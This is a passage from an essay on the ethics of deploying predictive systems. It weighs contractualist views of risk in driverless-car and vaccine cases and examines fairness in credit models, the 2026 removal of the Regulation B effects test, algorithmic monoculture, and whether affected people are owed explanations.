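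A case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen retells, explains the appeal. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them will hit it. Only one villager knows how to clear the mine, and she will catch pneumonia if she does it in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia for her. Each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so ex ante each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as hers (0.01 × 10 = 0.1), and she may leave the mine where it is. That seems wrong, because she knows that one of them will be badly hurt, and not knowing which one is a poor reason to discount his injury.

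The ex post view seems to forbid far too much. If a country allows flying, somebody will eventually die in a crash, while a ban would cost each traveller only time and money. On this view, those who die have the strongest complaint, so the country should ban flying. Several philosophers have made this point about aviation and bridge building, and Fried argues that non-aggregative principles, applied to ordinary risky conduct, would rule out all action. Scanlon answered that people may take risks if they also take reasonable precautions. James replies that the burden of taking more precautions is another complaint to weigh, and it won't outweigh a premature death. In the vaccine case, an ex post contractualist seems forced to choose the paralysing vaccine and leave a million children with one working leg.

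Driverless cars are easier to defend than planes because people in the town die either way. The 85 people the switch would save have the same complaint against human driving as the five have against the fleet. Scanlon allows the larger group to prevail when complaints are equally strong, so the town may switch. Philosophers dispute his argument for this tie-break, but Rüger, who is sympathetic to the ex post view, finds its conclusion very plausible.

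The ex post view is much more demanding when a deployment causes deaths and saves something other than lives. The margin in the MASAI screening trial, for example, allowed a few more interval cancers in exchange for less reading by radiologists. An ex post contractualist would ask whether the saved time spares anyone harm as bad as a late cancer diagnosis. It might if the radiologists used it to read urgent scans sooner. If the hospital used it to cut its wage bill, it is hard to see who would have a complaint as strong as that of a patient diagnosed late.

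Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view without having to ban planes. In his example, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to his death. A person's full complaint should therefore combine what happened to her with the risk she lived under. In the town, anyone killed on the road can complain of death, but the risk they can also complain of is 100 in a million with human drivers and 20 in a million with the fleet. This difference in risk favours the switch even before anyone counts the deaths.

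The vaccine case is harder for this proposal. The chancy vaccine is justified only if a child with a paralysed leg has a stronger complaint against the paralysing vaccine than a child who dies has against the chancy one. The paralysed child's complaint is supposed to be stronger because the child had faced certain paralysis, but this seems to count the paralysis twice. Suikkanen claims only that versions of his view that give risk enough weight produce the right answer. This may save the ex post view from refutation, but it can't help a town choose the weights unless the town already knows the right answer.

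Another way to defend the ex post view is to separate the decision from the act. Suppose a doctor gives Ann the chancy vaccine for good reasons, and she dies. We could say that the doctor decided reasonably but that Ann still has a full complaint about what the doctor did. Many people would probably say something similar about the pedestrian who stepped out from behind the lorry, and this might help explain why the company should compensate his family. But the distinction gives little guidance to the official who approves the fleet, because she has to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

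### Identified and statistical victims

Rüger thinks the ex ante view is wrong to depend on whether we can identify the victim in advance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. The villain makes a bystander choose between shots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and shots at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but splinter, permanently disfiguring the hostages. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would spare her, since death is far worse than what each of the others would suffer.

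Now make the boxes opaque, so that nobody knows who is in which. If a disfigured life scores 9.5 out of 10, each hostage can expect:

shots at the heavy boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

shot at the ordinary box: 1/26 × 0 + 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

The ex ante view therefore recommends killing the person in the ordinary box. Rüger objects that this sacrifices a life to spare other people a much smaller harm, which is what contractualism was supposed to prevent. A defender of Frick can reply that all 26 hostages, if they cared only about themselves, would vote for the killing. That reply seems decent if each of them really could have been in the ordinary box, but it is weaker if Zeta was always going to be there and the odds look equal only because we don't know that.

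*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) builds a theory on that difference, using cases adapted from Michael Otsuka. Officials can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. One will cost Bob Johnson of Florida a leg. The other will spread dust over California and kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, who has an untraceable genetic predisposition. On Frick's view, each Californian has only a trivial complaint, so the officials should release the dust. Steuwer disagrees because the dust is already certain to kill a particular person, even though nobody knows who it is. But if a truly random roulette wheel would pick the victim instead, no such person exists yet, and the officials may spin it. Philosophers call the person with the predisposition doomed and the victim of the wheel luckless.

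A trained model usually gives the same output for the same image. When a hospital runs one on a batch of mammograms, it is therefore already settled which woman's tumour the model will miss, even though nobody can identify her. When a radiologist misses a tumour because he is tired, the outcome is more a matter of chance, like the roulette wheel. If Steuwer is right, the woman has a stronger complaint against the software than against an equally accurate radiologist. The hospital could still use software that was clearly better, since Steuwer allows us to add up complaints that are close enough in strength. It is hard to believe that the woman should care whether a fixed flaw in the software or a radiologist's tiredness delayed her diagnosis. A better reason to treat the cases differently seems to be that somebody could find and repair the software's flaw.

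Steuwer also argues against the ex post view by changing how the risk arises. In one variation, 40 million independent guns replace the wheel, one aimed at each Californian and each with a one in 40 million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. In another, a gas has a one in 40 million chance of killing everybody. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases, so it seems we should treat them alike. Yet with the gas, even the unluckiest Californian has only a one in 40 million chance of dying, so nobody has a complaint strong enough to match Bob's complaint about his leg. An ex post contractualist can't both treat the three cases alike and discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is.

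This puzzle has a practical application to driverless fleets. Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, like the guns, but a fleet that runs the same software could fail all at once after a bad update, like the gas. Suppose the town's 20 expected deaths consisted of ten ordinary ones and a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people. Each resident's risk would be the same as before, so on the ex ante view nothing would have changed. Anyone who thinks the difference matters needs a reason other than individual risk, such as the damage that losing 10,000 people at once would do to the town itself.

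Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, responds that ex post contractualists never should have promised to treat equal expected deaths alike. Pulling the trigger of a six-chamber revolver with one round in it, aimed at a person, has the same expected loss as destroying an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. But we know that the person facing the revolver exists and that we owe him a justification, while the box may be empty, in which case there is nobody in it to owe one to. Zameska concludes that we should destroy the box rather than pull the trigger. A driverless car might face a similar choice between endangering a man on a crossing and hitting a parked van that could have someone asleep inside.

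The argument seems to have an alarming implication if the box has a one in six chance of holding 100 people. Zameska says this is because contractualism generally does not add up complaints, and accepts that some readers may take it as a reason to reject contractualism. In any case, it does not help the five in the town, because everyone either kind of driving might kill is an actual resident.

Frick's view also has trouble when many people are at risk. He imagines a trapped miner, Jones, who will die unless the company spends its money on a rescue. The company could instead make the mine safer, cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would save Jones, since no other miner has as strong a complaint. Rüger points out that an ex post contractualist might save him as well, because the chance that two or more of the others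 will die is only about 60%. With 1,000 future miners the expected loss is 20 lives, and Frick concedes that the ex ante view then goes too far in favoring Jones, so he adds people's general well-being as a separate consideration. Rüger finds this ad hoc and adds that ex post contractualists could make the same appeal to well-being to allow the chancy vaccine.

Francis makes the same point with a choice between saving one named Californian and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker's risk of death is only one in 10,000, so an ex ante contractualist seems committed to saving the Californian. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree, since 800 people would die. Francis concludes that even a small risk of death must count against a certain death, so enough small risks can outweigh it.

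This dispute matters in practice because a pedestrian killed by a driverless car has a name and a family, while the people such cars save never find out. But priority for identified victims applies only to people we can still save. When officials decide whether to suspend the fleet after the pedestrian's death, the future victims are statistical whether or not they suspend it, and even Frick's view gives no reason to prefer the option with more victims.

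### When the risk rises for some people

So far, everyone in the town has faced the same danger. Suppose instead that 100,000 residents are cyclists, who are fairly safe with human drivers, and that the other 900,000 face most of the danger.

| | Number of people | Yearly risk with human drivers | Yearly risk with the fleet | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
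| Cyclists | 100,000 | 10 per million | 20 per million | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 110 per million | 20 per million | 99 | 18 |
| Whole town | 1,000,000 | 100 per million | 20 per million | 100 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, and everybody now faces an equal risk, but the cyclists' risk has doubled.

A consequentialist still says to switch. An ex ante contractualist now has to compare complaints, because switching would raise each cyclist's risk by 10 in a million. Not switching would leave each of the others with a risk 90 in a million higher than if the town switched. The others have the stronger complaint, so the town may switch.

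The sizes of the two groups do not affect that comparison. If 950,000 residents were cyclists, human drivers would kill about 15 people a year and the fleet would kill 20. Each non-cyclist would still have the stronger complaint, so the ex ante view would still favour the fleet although it killed more people. This shows that the view is not simply cost-benefit analysis, but it does little to recommend the view. Frick could appeal to general well-being again to avoid the result.

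On the simple ex post view, the doubling makes no difference. The people the switch kills and the people it saves have equally strong complaints, because each complains of death, so the larger group prevails. Suikkanen's version also supports the switch, because a non-cyclist killed by a human driver has faced a risk of 110 in a million, while a cyclist killed by the fleet has faced a risk of only 20 in a million. Francis would add up everyone's risk of death and reach the same result. Steuwer would ask why cyclists die. If the software has a fixed blind spot for, say, low recumbent bicycles, their riders face a much higher risk than the average cyclist and have a stronger complaint.

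The cyclists lose on nearly every view, yet they seem to have a fair grievance. They were safe, they did nothing to endanger anyone, and the town has made their lives riskier for other people's benefit. Berkey offers an explanation in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. He argues that companies should program driverless cars to spread risk as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. One such reason is reducing the total harm, which takes priority over equality. Another may be that people who create a danger for their own benefit should bear more of it. People who choose to ride in cars expose others to serious danger, while cyclists expose others to very little and pedestrians to none. If that is right, the equal risk of 20 in a million is not obviously fair to the cyclists.

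It also suggests that the town has compared too few options. Suppose the company could make its cars give cyclists more room, which would return the cyclists' risk to 10 in a million but cause a few more collisions between cars. If the total stayed at 20 deaths, the other 900,000 people would face a risk of about 21 in a million instead of 20. The cyclists' complaint against the original version would be about nine times as strong as the others' complaint against this one. An ex ante contractualist should therefore insist on the cyclist-friendly version, while a consequentialist would be indifferent between the two.

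They disagree if treating cyclists more safely causes more deaths overall. Suppose it raised the total to 25 deaths a year. Compared with the original version, each cyclist's risk would fall by 10 in a million, and everyone else's would rise by about 7 in a million, to about 27. An ex ante contractualist who refuses to weigh the number of people affected has to accept the five extra deaths. Berkey generally puts the lower total first, but he also suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several people inside it, so it is unclear which version he would choose. Five more deaths a year seems too many to accept for lowering each cyclist's risk by one in 100,000, so the consequentialist has the better case here.

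Berkey is mainly concerned with how risk is divided between people in driverless cars and people in ordinary ones. In one of his cases, a bus with 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a driverless car on a cliffside road. If the car keeps to its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus driver will lose control and everyone on the bus will die. If it drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has about a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be fine. A company could program its cars to protect their occupants in every such conflict. That would lead to more deaths and shift risk onto people in ordinary cars, who will probably be poorer while driverless cars are expensive.

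Buyers of driverless cars might answer that they have earned some priority by making the roads safer. Berkey would accept this if everybody could afford the safer car, because those who still chose to drive would then be imposing a danger they could have avoided. He does not accept it while people in ordinary cars have no real choice.

A company can also say that even a car that puts its occupants first makes everyone safer than they are now, so nobody has a complaint. This is the ex ante argument again, and Berkey agrees that we should prefer unequal gains in safety to no improvement. He doubts that we face that choice, since a company could instead teach customers that a driverless car is much safer for them even if it treats everyone alike. He cites a 2016 American study in which most people said they would prefer to buy a car that puts its occupants first. That preference does not show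 that they would refuse to buy the fairer one.

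## Checking who the errors fall on

The cyclists in the town could see from the figures that their risk would double. Borrowers rarely get figures like that. A bank can truthfully report that its new model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers, even if most of its mistakes fall on one group of applicants, or on the same people at every bank in town. Other applicants may be refused only because the bank happened to pick one of several equally good models. The average error can be the same in all these cases, so whoever decides on deployment has to check for each of them.

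### Groups that gain less from a better model

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked who would gain if American mortgage lenders switched from traditional statistics to machine learning. They predicted each borrower's chance of default with a logit model, a standard statistical formula, and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up complicated interactions between facts about the borrower. According to their VoxEU summary of an early version, which covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, the random forest rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the logit model had, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

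Neither model used race as an input, but a flexible model might still infer a borrower's race from other data. To test for this, Fuster and colleagues added race to the old model, measured how much its predictions improved, and then switched to the random forest. Adding race produced less than 10% of the total improvement. The random forest's improvement came mostly from combinations of income, credit score and loan size that actually predict default, and the risky combinations are more common in some groups than others. A lender therefore could not close the gap just by preventing the model from inferring race.

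A borrower who loses out in this comparison may really be a worse risk than the old model predicted. If so, he has lost the benefit of an old error, and his complaint is weaker than the cyclists'. Fuster and colleagues also estimated that, once lenders responded, machine learning would widen the gaps in interest rates but help disadvantaged groups get approved. Whether that is good for Black and Hispanic borrowers overall depends on how much a mortgage is worth to somebody who could not get one before, which a study of default predictions cannot measure. The data also left out everyone whom lenders had refused.

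### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) merged the credit records of 50 million Americans with property deeds and demographic data. To learn about some of the people who had been refused mortgages, they checked whether those people kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

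Better modelling barely narrowed the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and also tried giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training, using both logit models and machine learning on hundreds of facts from credit reports. About half of the gap came from what was in the files, such as few loans on record or a short credit history. Some of the rest may exist because default is harder to predict for some groups.

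They also estimated a model of how mortgage lenders decide, and found that the random noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other people's. An invented example shows why this hurts good borrowers. Suppose true creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person's score is the true value plus noise with standard deviation n. A lender who knows how noisy the score is should discount it:

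best estimate = score / (1 + n²)

Suppose two applicants both score 2, well above average. If n is 0.5 for the first, the lender's best estimate is 1.6. If n is 2.2 times as large for the second, or 1.1, the best estimate is only about 0.9. With a cut-off at 1, the lender approves the first and refuses the second, although their scores are the same. For people who score −2, a noisier score raises the lender's estimate instead of lowering it. So the borrowers harmed by a thin file are the reliable ones, because they can't prove that they are reliable.

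Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who are now refused even though lending to them makes economic sense. The problem also perpetuates itself, because someone who can't get a loan doesn't build up the record that would help her get the next one. A bank that wants to make fewer mistakes about these applicants might do better to spend money on new information, such as records of rent payments, than on a more complicated model of the information it already has.

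### Which gap to measure

A model can be equally reliable for two groups and still lead a bank to refuse many more good borrowers in one of them. In this invented example, a bank lends to everyone its model rates as safe. The ratings are equally reliable because, in both groups, 90% of the people rated safe would repay and 40% of those rated risky would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
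| Rated safe | 800 | 400 |
| Rated risky | 200 | 600 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay but refused | 80 | 240 |

A good borrower has a 10% chance of refusal in group A and a 40% chance in group B. The bank could narrow the gap by approving some people in group B whom the model rates as risky. But then it would be refusing people in group A with the same rating, and they could reasonably ask why.

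Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, discusses a similar complaint from a man who loses a job interview after his employer adjusts its model to treat women better. Binns thinks that people who argue about which fairness measure to use are often really disagreeing about why the groups differ. In his college admissions example, if a panel decides that adversity lowers one group's test scores by about 100 points, then a 1500 from that group shows the same merit as a 1600 from the other. Treating those two applicants alike is then fair to them as individuals and to the groups.

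This works better for colleges than for banks. A college can reward effort, but a bank needs its money back, and a borrower who can't repay gains little from getting the loan. If group B's members default more often because they earn less, then approving more of them at the same rating means more defaults, whoever is to blame for the low earnings. If the model just has less data about them, better data would help both the bank and the borrowers. The bank should find out which is the case before it chooses a measure.

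### The American rule of April 2026

Until this year, federal regulations treated some of these gaps as discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice would have met that need about as well.

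On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a rule removing the test, effective July 21. Lenders are still prohibited from treating people differently because of their race or deliberately using a neutral fact as a stand-in for race, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Under the old test, a borrower challenging the random forest in the mortgage study could have pointed to its unequal results, and the lender could have replied that it needed the model's accuracy. The question would then have been whether a fairer model could predict default about as well. Under the new rule, the borrower has to show that the lender intended to disadvantage a group.

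The CFPB mainly argues that the Act's wording does not support an effects test. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports the industry's practical argument that lenders need predictable rules and could face scrutiny without having intended to discriminate or clearly broken the statute. Some lenders also argue that liability for unequal results pushes them to take race into account, which federal law forbids. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument in a lawsuit against a New Jersey rule on disparate impact (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

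In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, disputes the CFPB's reading of the Act. It argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court had already read similar words in employment law as covering unequal effects. Congress knew of that ruling when it wrote the Act and has since amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

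The courts will have to settle what the statute means. As policy, a test of intent seems badly suited to opaque models, because nobody chooses their weights, so there may be no intent to find. Defenders of the new rule are right that unequal results don't prove wrongdoing, as the example with groups A and B shows, but the old test allowed for that by letting a lender keep its model if it had a good enough business reason.

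The effects test survives in other laws. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact under that Act in 2015. That ruling stands even if the federal housing department withdraws its own disparate impact regulation, as it proposed in January 2026. Some states also have strong laws, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. The rule also leaves the requirements for notices of refusal unchanged. But the Fair Housing Act would not cover a loan for a van, so if the man who wanted one suspects that the bank's model disadvantages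 people like him, he now has to hope that his state's law will help.

### The same people refused everywhere

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good applicant will be refused by all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten buy the same model, the chance is one in ten.

If a million good applicants each apply to all ten lenders, there will be about a million wrongful refusals whether the lenders use independent models or share one. With independent models, about 65% of the applicants get at least one refusal, but practically everyone gets a loan. With a shared model, 900,000 people get no refusals and 100,000 are refused by all ten lenders. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would notice anything wrong by checking its own results.

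*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that this kind of exclusion is unfair even if overall accuracy is high. Both kinds of contractualist should be sympathetic. Before anyone applies, sharing a model raises each good applicant's chance of ending up without a loan from almost nothing to 10%. Afterwards, 100,000 people have a serious complaint, while the others have avoided only the nuisance of a refusal or two.

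It happens in hiring as well. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell the story of Kyle Behm from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Employers kept rejecting Behm's applications, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. Something similar could happen in medicine if the woman whose tumour the software missed went for a second opinion at a hospital that used the same software.

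Ten truly independent lenders are not a realistic comparison, however, because lenders used the same credit files and bought the same scores long before they used machine learning. Some good applicants were already refused everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) offers a way to measure how much worse a shared model makes this. It divides the share of people refused everywhere by the share we would expect if the refusals were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, we would expect 1% to be refused by both. If 4% are, the ratio is 4. A regulator could track this ratio as lenders change their models, which no single lender can do.

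Even a little variety among models helps a lot. If the ten lenders were split among three independent models, only one good applicant in a thousand would be rejected by all ten.

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics exaggerate the danger. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the employers share an algorithm or not. In a smaller example, two employers each hire one of three candidates. If every possible ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, with or without a shared algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when all the employers use one ranking.

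Loans differ from jobs because a bank can usually lend to everybody above its cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan concede that with fixed cut-offs, people do better under a variety of algorithms, although they attribute this to an increase in the number of places. We would expect that increase in credit, because lenders with different models would together approve more people.

Some of those people would default, though, which seems to me the best defence of a shared model. Suppose each of the ten lenders wrongly approves 10% of the applicants who would default. About 65% of those applicants would find at least one willing lender if the models were independent, but only 10% would if the lenders shared a model. Those loans would hurt the borrowers as well as the lenders, who would probably respond by raising rates or tightening their cut-offs. So wrongful exclusion would not stay as low as one in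 ten billion with independent lenders, and a fair comparison has to count the bad loans too.

Another argument for variety concerns accuracy rather than fairness. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. Each bank could therefore pass the test in premise 1 while the banks together failed it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one algorithm could combine the predictions of all the others and do at least as well as those algorithms do separately, but doubt that competing firms could build it in practice.

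Creel would prefer organisations to randomise some of their decisions. In credit, that might mean using a lottery to approve a few applicants just below the cut-off. This would also help fill the gap in banks' records about refused people.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Variety is possible because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

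Suppose a bank has two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 past borrowers correctly. If both are wrong about the same 100 people, it doesn't matter which one the bank uses. If they share only 50 mistakes, each is also wrong about 50 people the other gets right, so they disagree on 100 people. For one applicant in ten, the result then depends on which model the bank chose, and that may come down to the random numbers used to start training or which month's data an engineer used.

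This is awkward for anyone who wants the system's record to justify each decision. The record is a good reason to use one of the two models, but not to choose this one over the other. If the man who wanted a van is one of those 100 people, the bank can't justify refusing him by citing its model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have approved him.

Chance also affects human decisions. A loan officer may be tired, or a stricter colleague may be on duty, and Goldberg's study of clinicians suggests how inconsistent experts are. But a rejected applicant can come back another day and get a different officer. A fixed model will reject the same file every time, and if other lenders use it too, they will all reject him because of the same arbitrary choice.

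The bank can reduce the problem by training many models and averaging their predictions. That makes any one random choice matter less, although the average still depends on the data and the kinds of model the bank tried. If good models disagree about an applicant, the evidence about him is probably weak, and a person should review his case before the bank refuses him.

A gap between groups is also harder to excuse when the lender could use an equally accurate model that refuses far fewer good borrowers in group B. The old effects test gave lenders a legal reason to look for the fairer model. They can still look for it, but a lender that compares models by their racial effects may worry about the mortgage bankers' argument that the law bars it from considering race.

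### Judging one person by other people's records

However a bank chooses its model, it will judge applicants partly by how other people have behaved. Courts are wary of doing this. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. In a civil case, the organisers need only show that their claim is more likely than not. Any spectator they sue has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, so it seems they should win against everyone, including the 499 who paid. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. If only ten people had paid, the chance would be 99%, and suing every spectator would still seem wrong, although a court might well accept an eyewitness who was less reliable than that.

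David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggest that the difference is whether the evidence depends on what the person did. If the spectator had bought a ticket, an honest witness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence, but the numbers at the gate would have been almost the same. People also have less reason to buy a ticket if the court will hold them liable anyway.

A credit file contains both kinds of evidence. The van buyer can keep his payment record clean by paying on time, but the default rate in his postcode would be the same whether he paid or not. If the bank used a simple scorecard, he could see how much each of these counted. With an opaque model, neither he nor the bank can easily tell whether the decision was based on his own conduct or his neighbours'.

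The comparison with courts is limited. A court finds that someone did something wrong, while a bank acts on a prediction about events that no one can have witnessed yet. Insurers and doctors also act on predictions.

A stricter view would rule out all such bets. Binns describes an ideal of "individual justice", which requires us to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances and not by generalising from earlier cases. No predictive model can meet this standard, because a model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded facts. Recording more facts makes the groups of people who share them smaller, but the model still generalises.

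But people generalise too. A loan officer who trusts an applicant for keeping the same job for ten years is relying on how she has seen other people with steady jobs behave. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that even evidence we think of as individual works this way, since we believe an eyewitness only because eyewitnesses in similar conditions have usually been right. The officer's generalisations may also be cruder than the model's, and she may not know she is making them.

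The officer can notice a fact that the model never received. Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan build on this in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that whoever applies a statistical rule should take seriously the possibility that it does not fit the person in front of them, though they do not claim that everyone is an exception. The more harm a decision could do, the more certain the decision-maker should be that the rule fits. On this view, a bank could refuse a small loan on fairly weak evidence, while a court would need much stronger evidence to keep someone in prison because of a risk score.

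This seems more reasonable than a ban on statistics, but it runs into Meehl's broken-leg problem, since people tend to make too many exceptions. A bank could limit second looks to applicants who have thin files or on whom equally good models disagree, because the statistics are weakest there. It should then track repayment by the applicants its staff approve, to find out whether the staff are spotting real exceptions.

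## Deciding whether the affected person is owed a reason

The bank's model is more accurate than its loan officers, the bank has checked for gaps between groups, and an employee reviewed the van buyer's file before turning him down. When the buyer phones to ask why, the employee can truthfully say that the model is right more often than the loan officers were. If the bank owes him more than that, premise 3 of the argument for deployment fails, because switching to the model took away something he was due. Some laws require lenders to give reasons, but he might have a moral claim to one even where no law does.

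### The case that a good record is enough

The best-known defence of opaque systems is Alex John London's comparison of them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, but they quote his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring patients some other benefit.

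The history of breast surgery supports him. For decades surgeons preferred radical mastectomy, on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. When trials finally compared it with less drastic operations, they showed that the theory was false. Many women had gone through a worse operation than they needed because doctors had accepted the theory without testing it.

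Durán and Jongsma base the same position on the theory of knowledge. As Buijsman describes their view, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Besides test scores, reliability depends on how people built and maintain the system and on whether experts think its inputs are relevant to the answer. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, however well it scored.

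But this is a theory about when a user may believe an output. The bank employee can be fully justified in believing that the man is a bad risk, just as she could be justified in believing a colleague who is always right but never explains himself. She may still owe the man a better reason than "my colleague is always right."

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A doctor prescribing a drug can say why this patient needs it, and can usually point to better evidence than there is for diagnostic software. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, while tests of diagnostic software usually measure whether its outputs match the correct labels. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) noted that most medical AI had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually with no clinical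 trial. A hospital is in roughly the same position as a doctor prescribing a tested drug if it relies on the MASAI trial, but not if it has only accuracy figures.

Without an explanation, people can also misunderstand what a model has learned. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

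London replies that the model accurately predicted death under normal treatment. The mistake would be using that prediction for a different decision, so hospitals should test a model on the exact decision they want it for. He is right, but somebody has to think of that test first, whereas a readable model can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for.

### Whether doctors make better use of a model they understand

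Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can do patients more good if doctors understand it, because a model's advice helps only when doctors follow it. Suppose doctors working alone get 800 of 1,000 cases right, an opaque model would get 900, and a simpler model would get 870. If the doctors adopt the opaque model's answer in a random 30% of cases, they will get about 830 right (0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 900). If they trust the simpler model enough to adopt its answer in 60% of cases, they will get about 842 right (0.4 × 800 + 0.6 × 870).

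Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm that does better than their own judgement. It is most common when people are experts, have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake, or find it opaque. In an experiment Buijsman describes, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55.5% right by themselves and 53.9% right with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. The advice didn't help because they stuck to their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system.

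People can also rely too much on a model. In another study that Buijsman reports, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with help from AI. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

It is much less clear that explanations solve either problem. In most of the experiments Buijsman reviews, telling people which factors mattered most to the model barely changed how well they did, although a few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did help. Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites research suggesting that explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. A hospital should therefore test its doctors with each model before assuming they will do better with the simple one. The argument also doesn't apply where a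 model acts alone, as in a driverless car.

### Reasons as a way to run one's own life

Other arguments for explanation do not depend on better outcomes. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which includes navigating an institution's rules and holding it to account for its mistakes. If a man learns that a bank refused him credit because his credit cards were at their limit, he can pay them down and try again. If the bank refused him because of a debt belonging to someone with the same name, he can complain. Without a reason, he may spend a year fixing something that never counted against him. His ability to influence the result would matter even if giving reasons did not reduce the number of mistakes the bank made.

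A bank could meet part of this need by publishing what its model predicts, what data it uses and how often it is wrong. Buijsman has proposed disclosures of this kind, but he accepts that they help people object to a system more than to an individual decision. But if the bank discloses everything, an applicant who knows the exact rule can sometimes raise his score without becoming more likely to repay.

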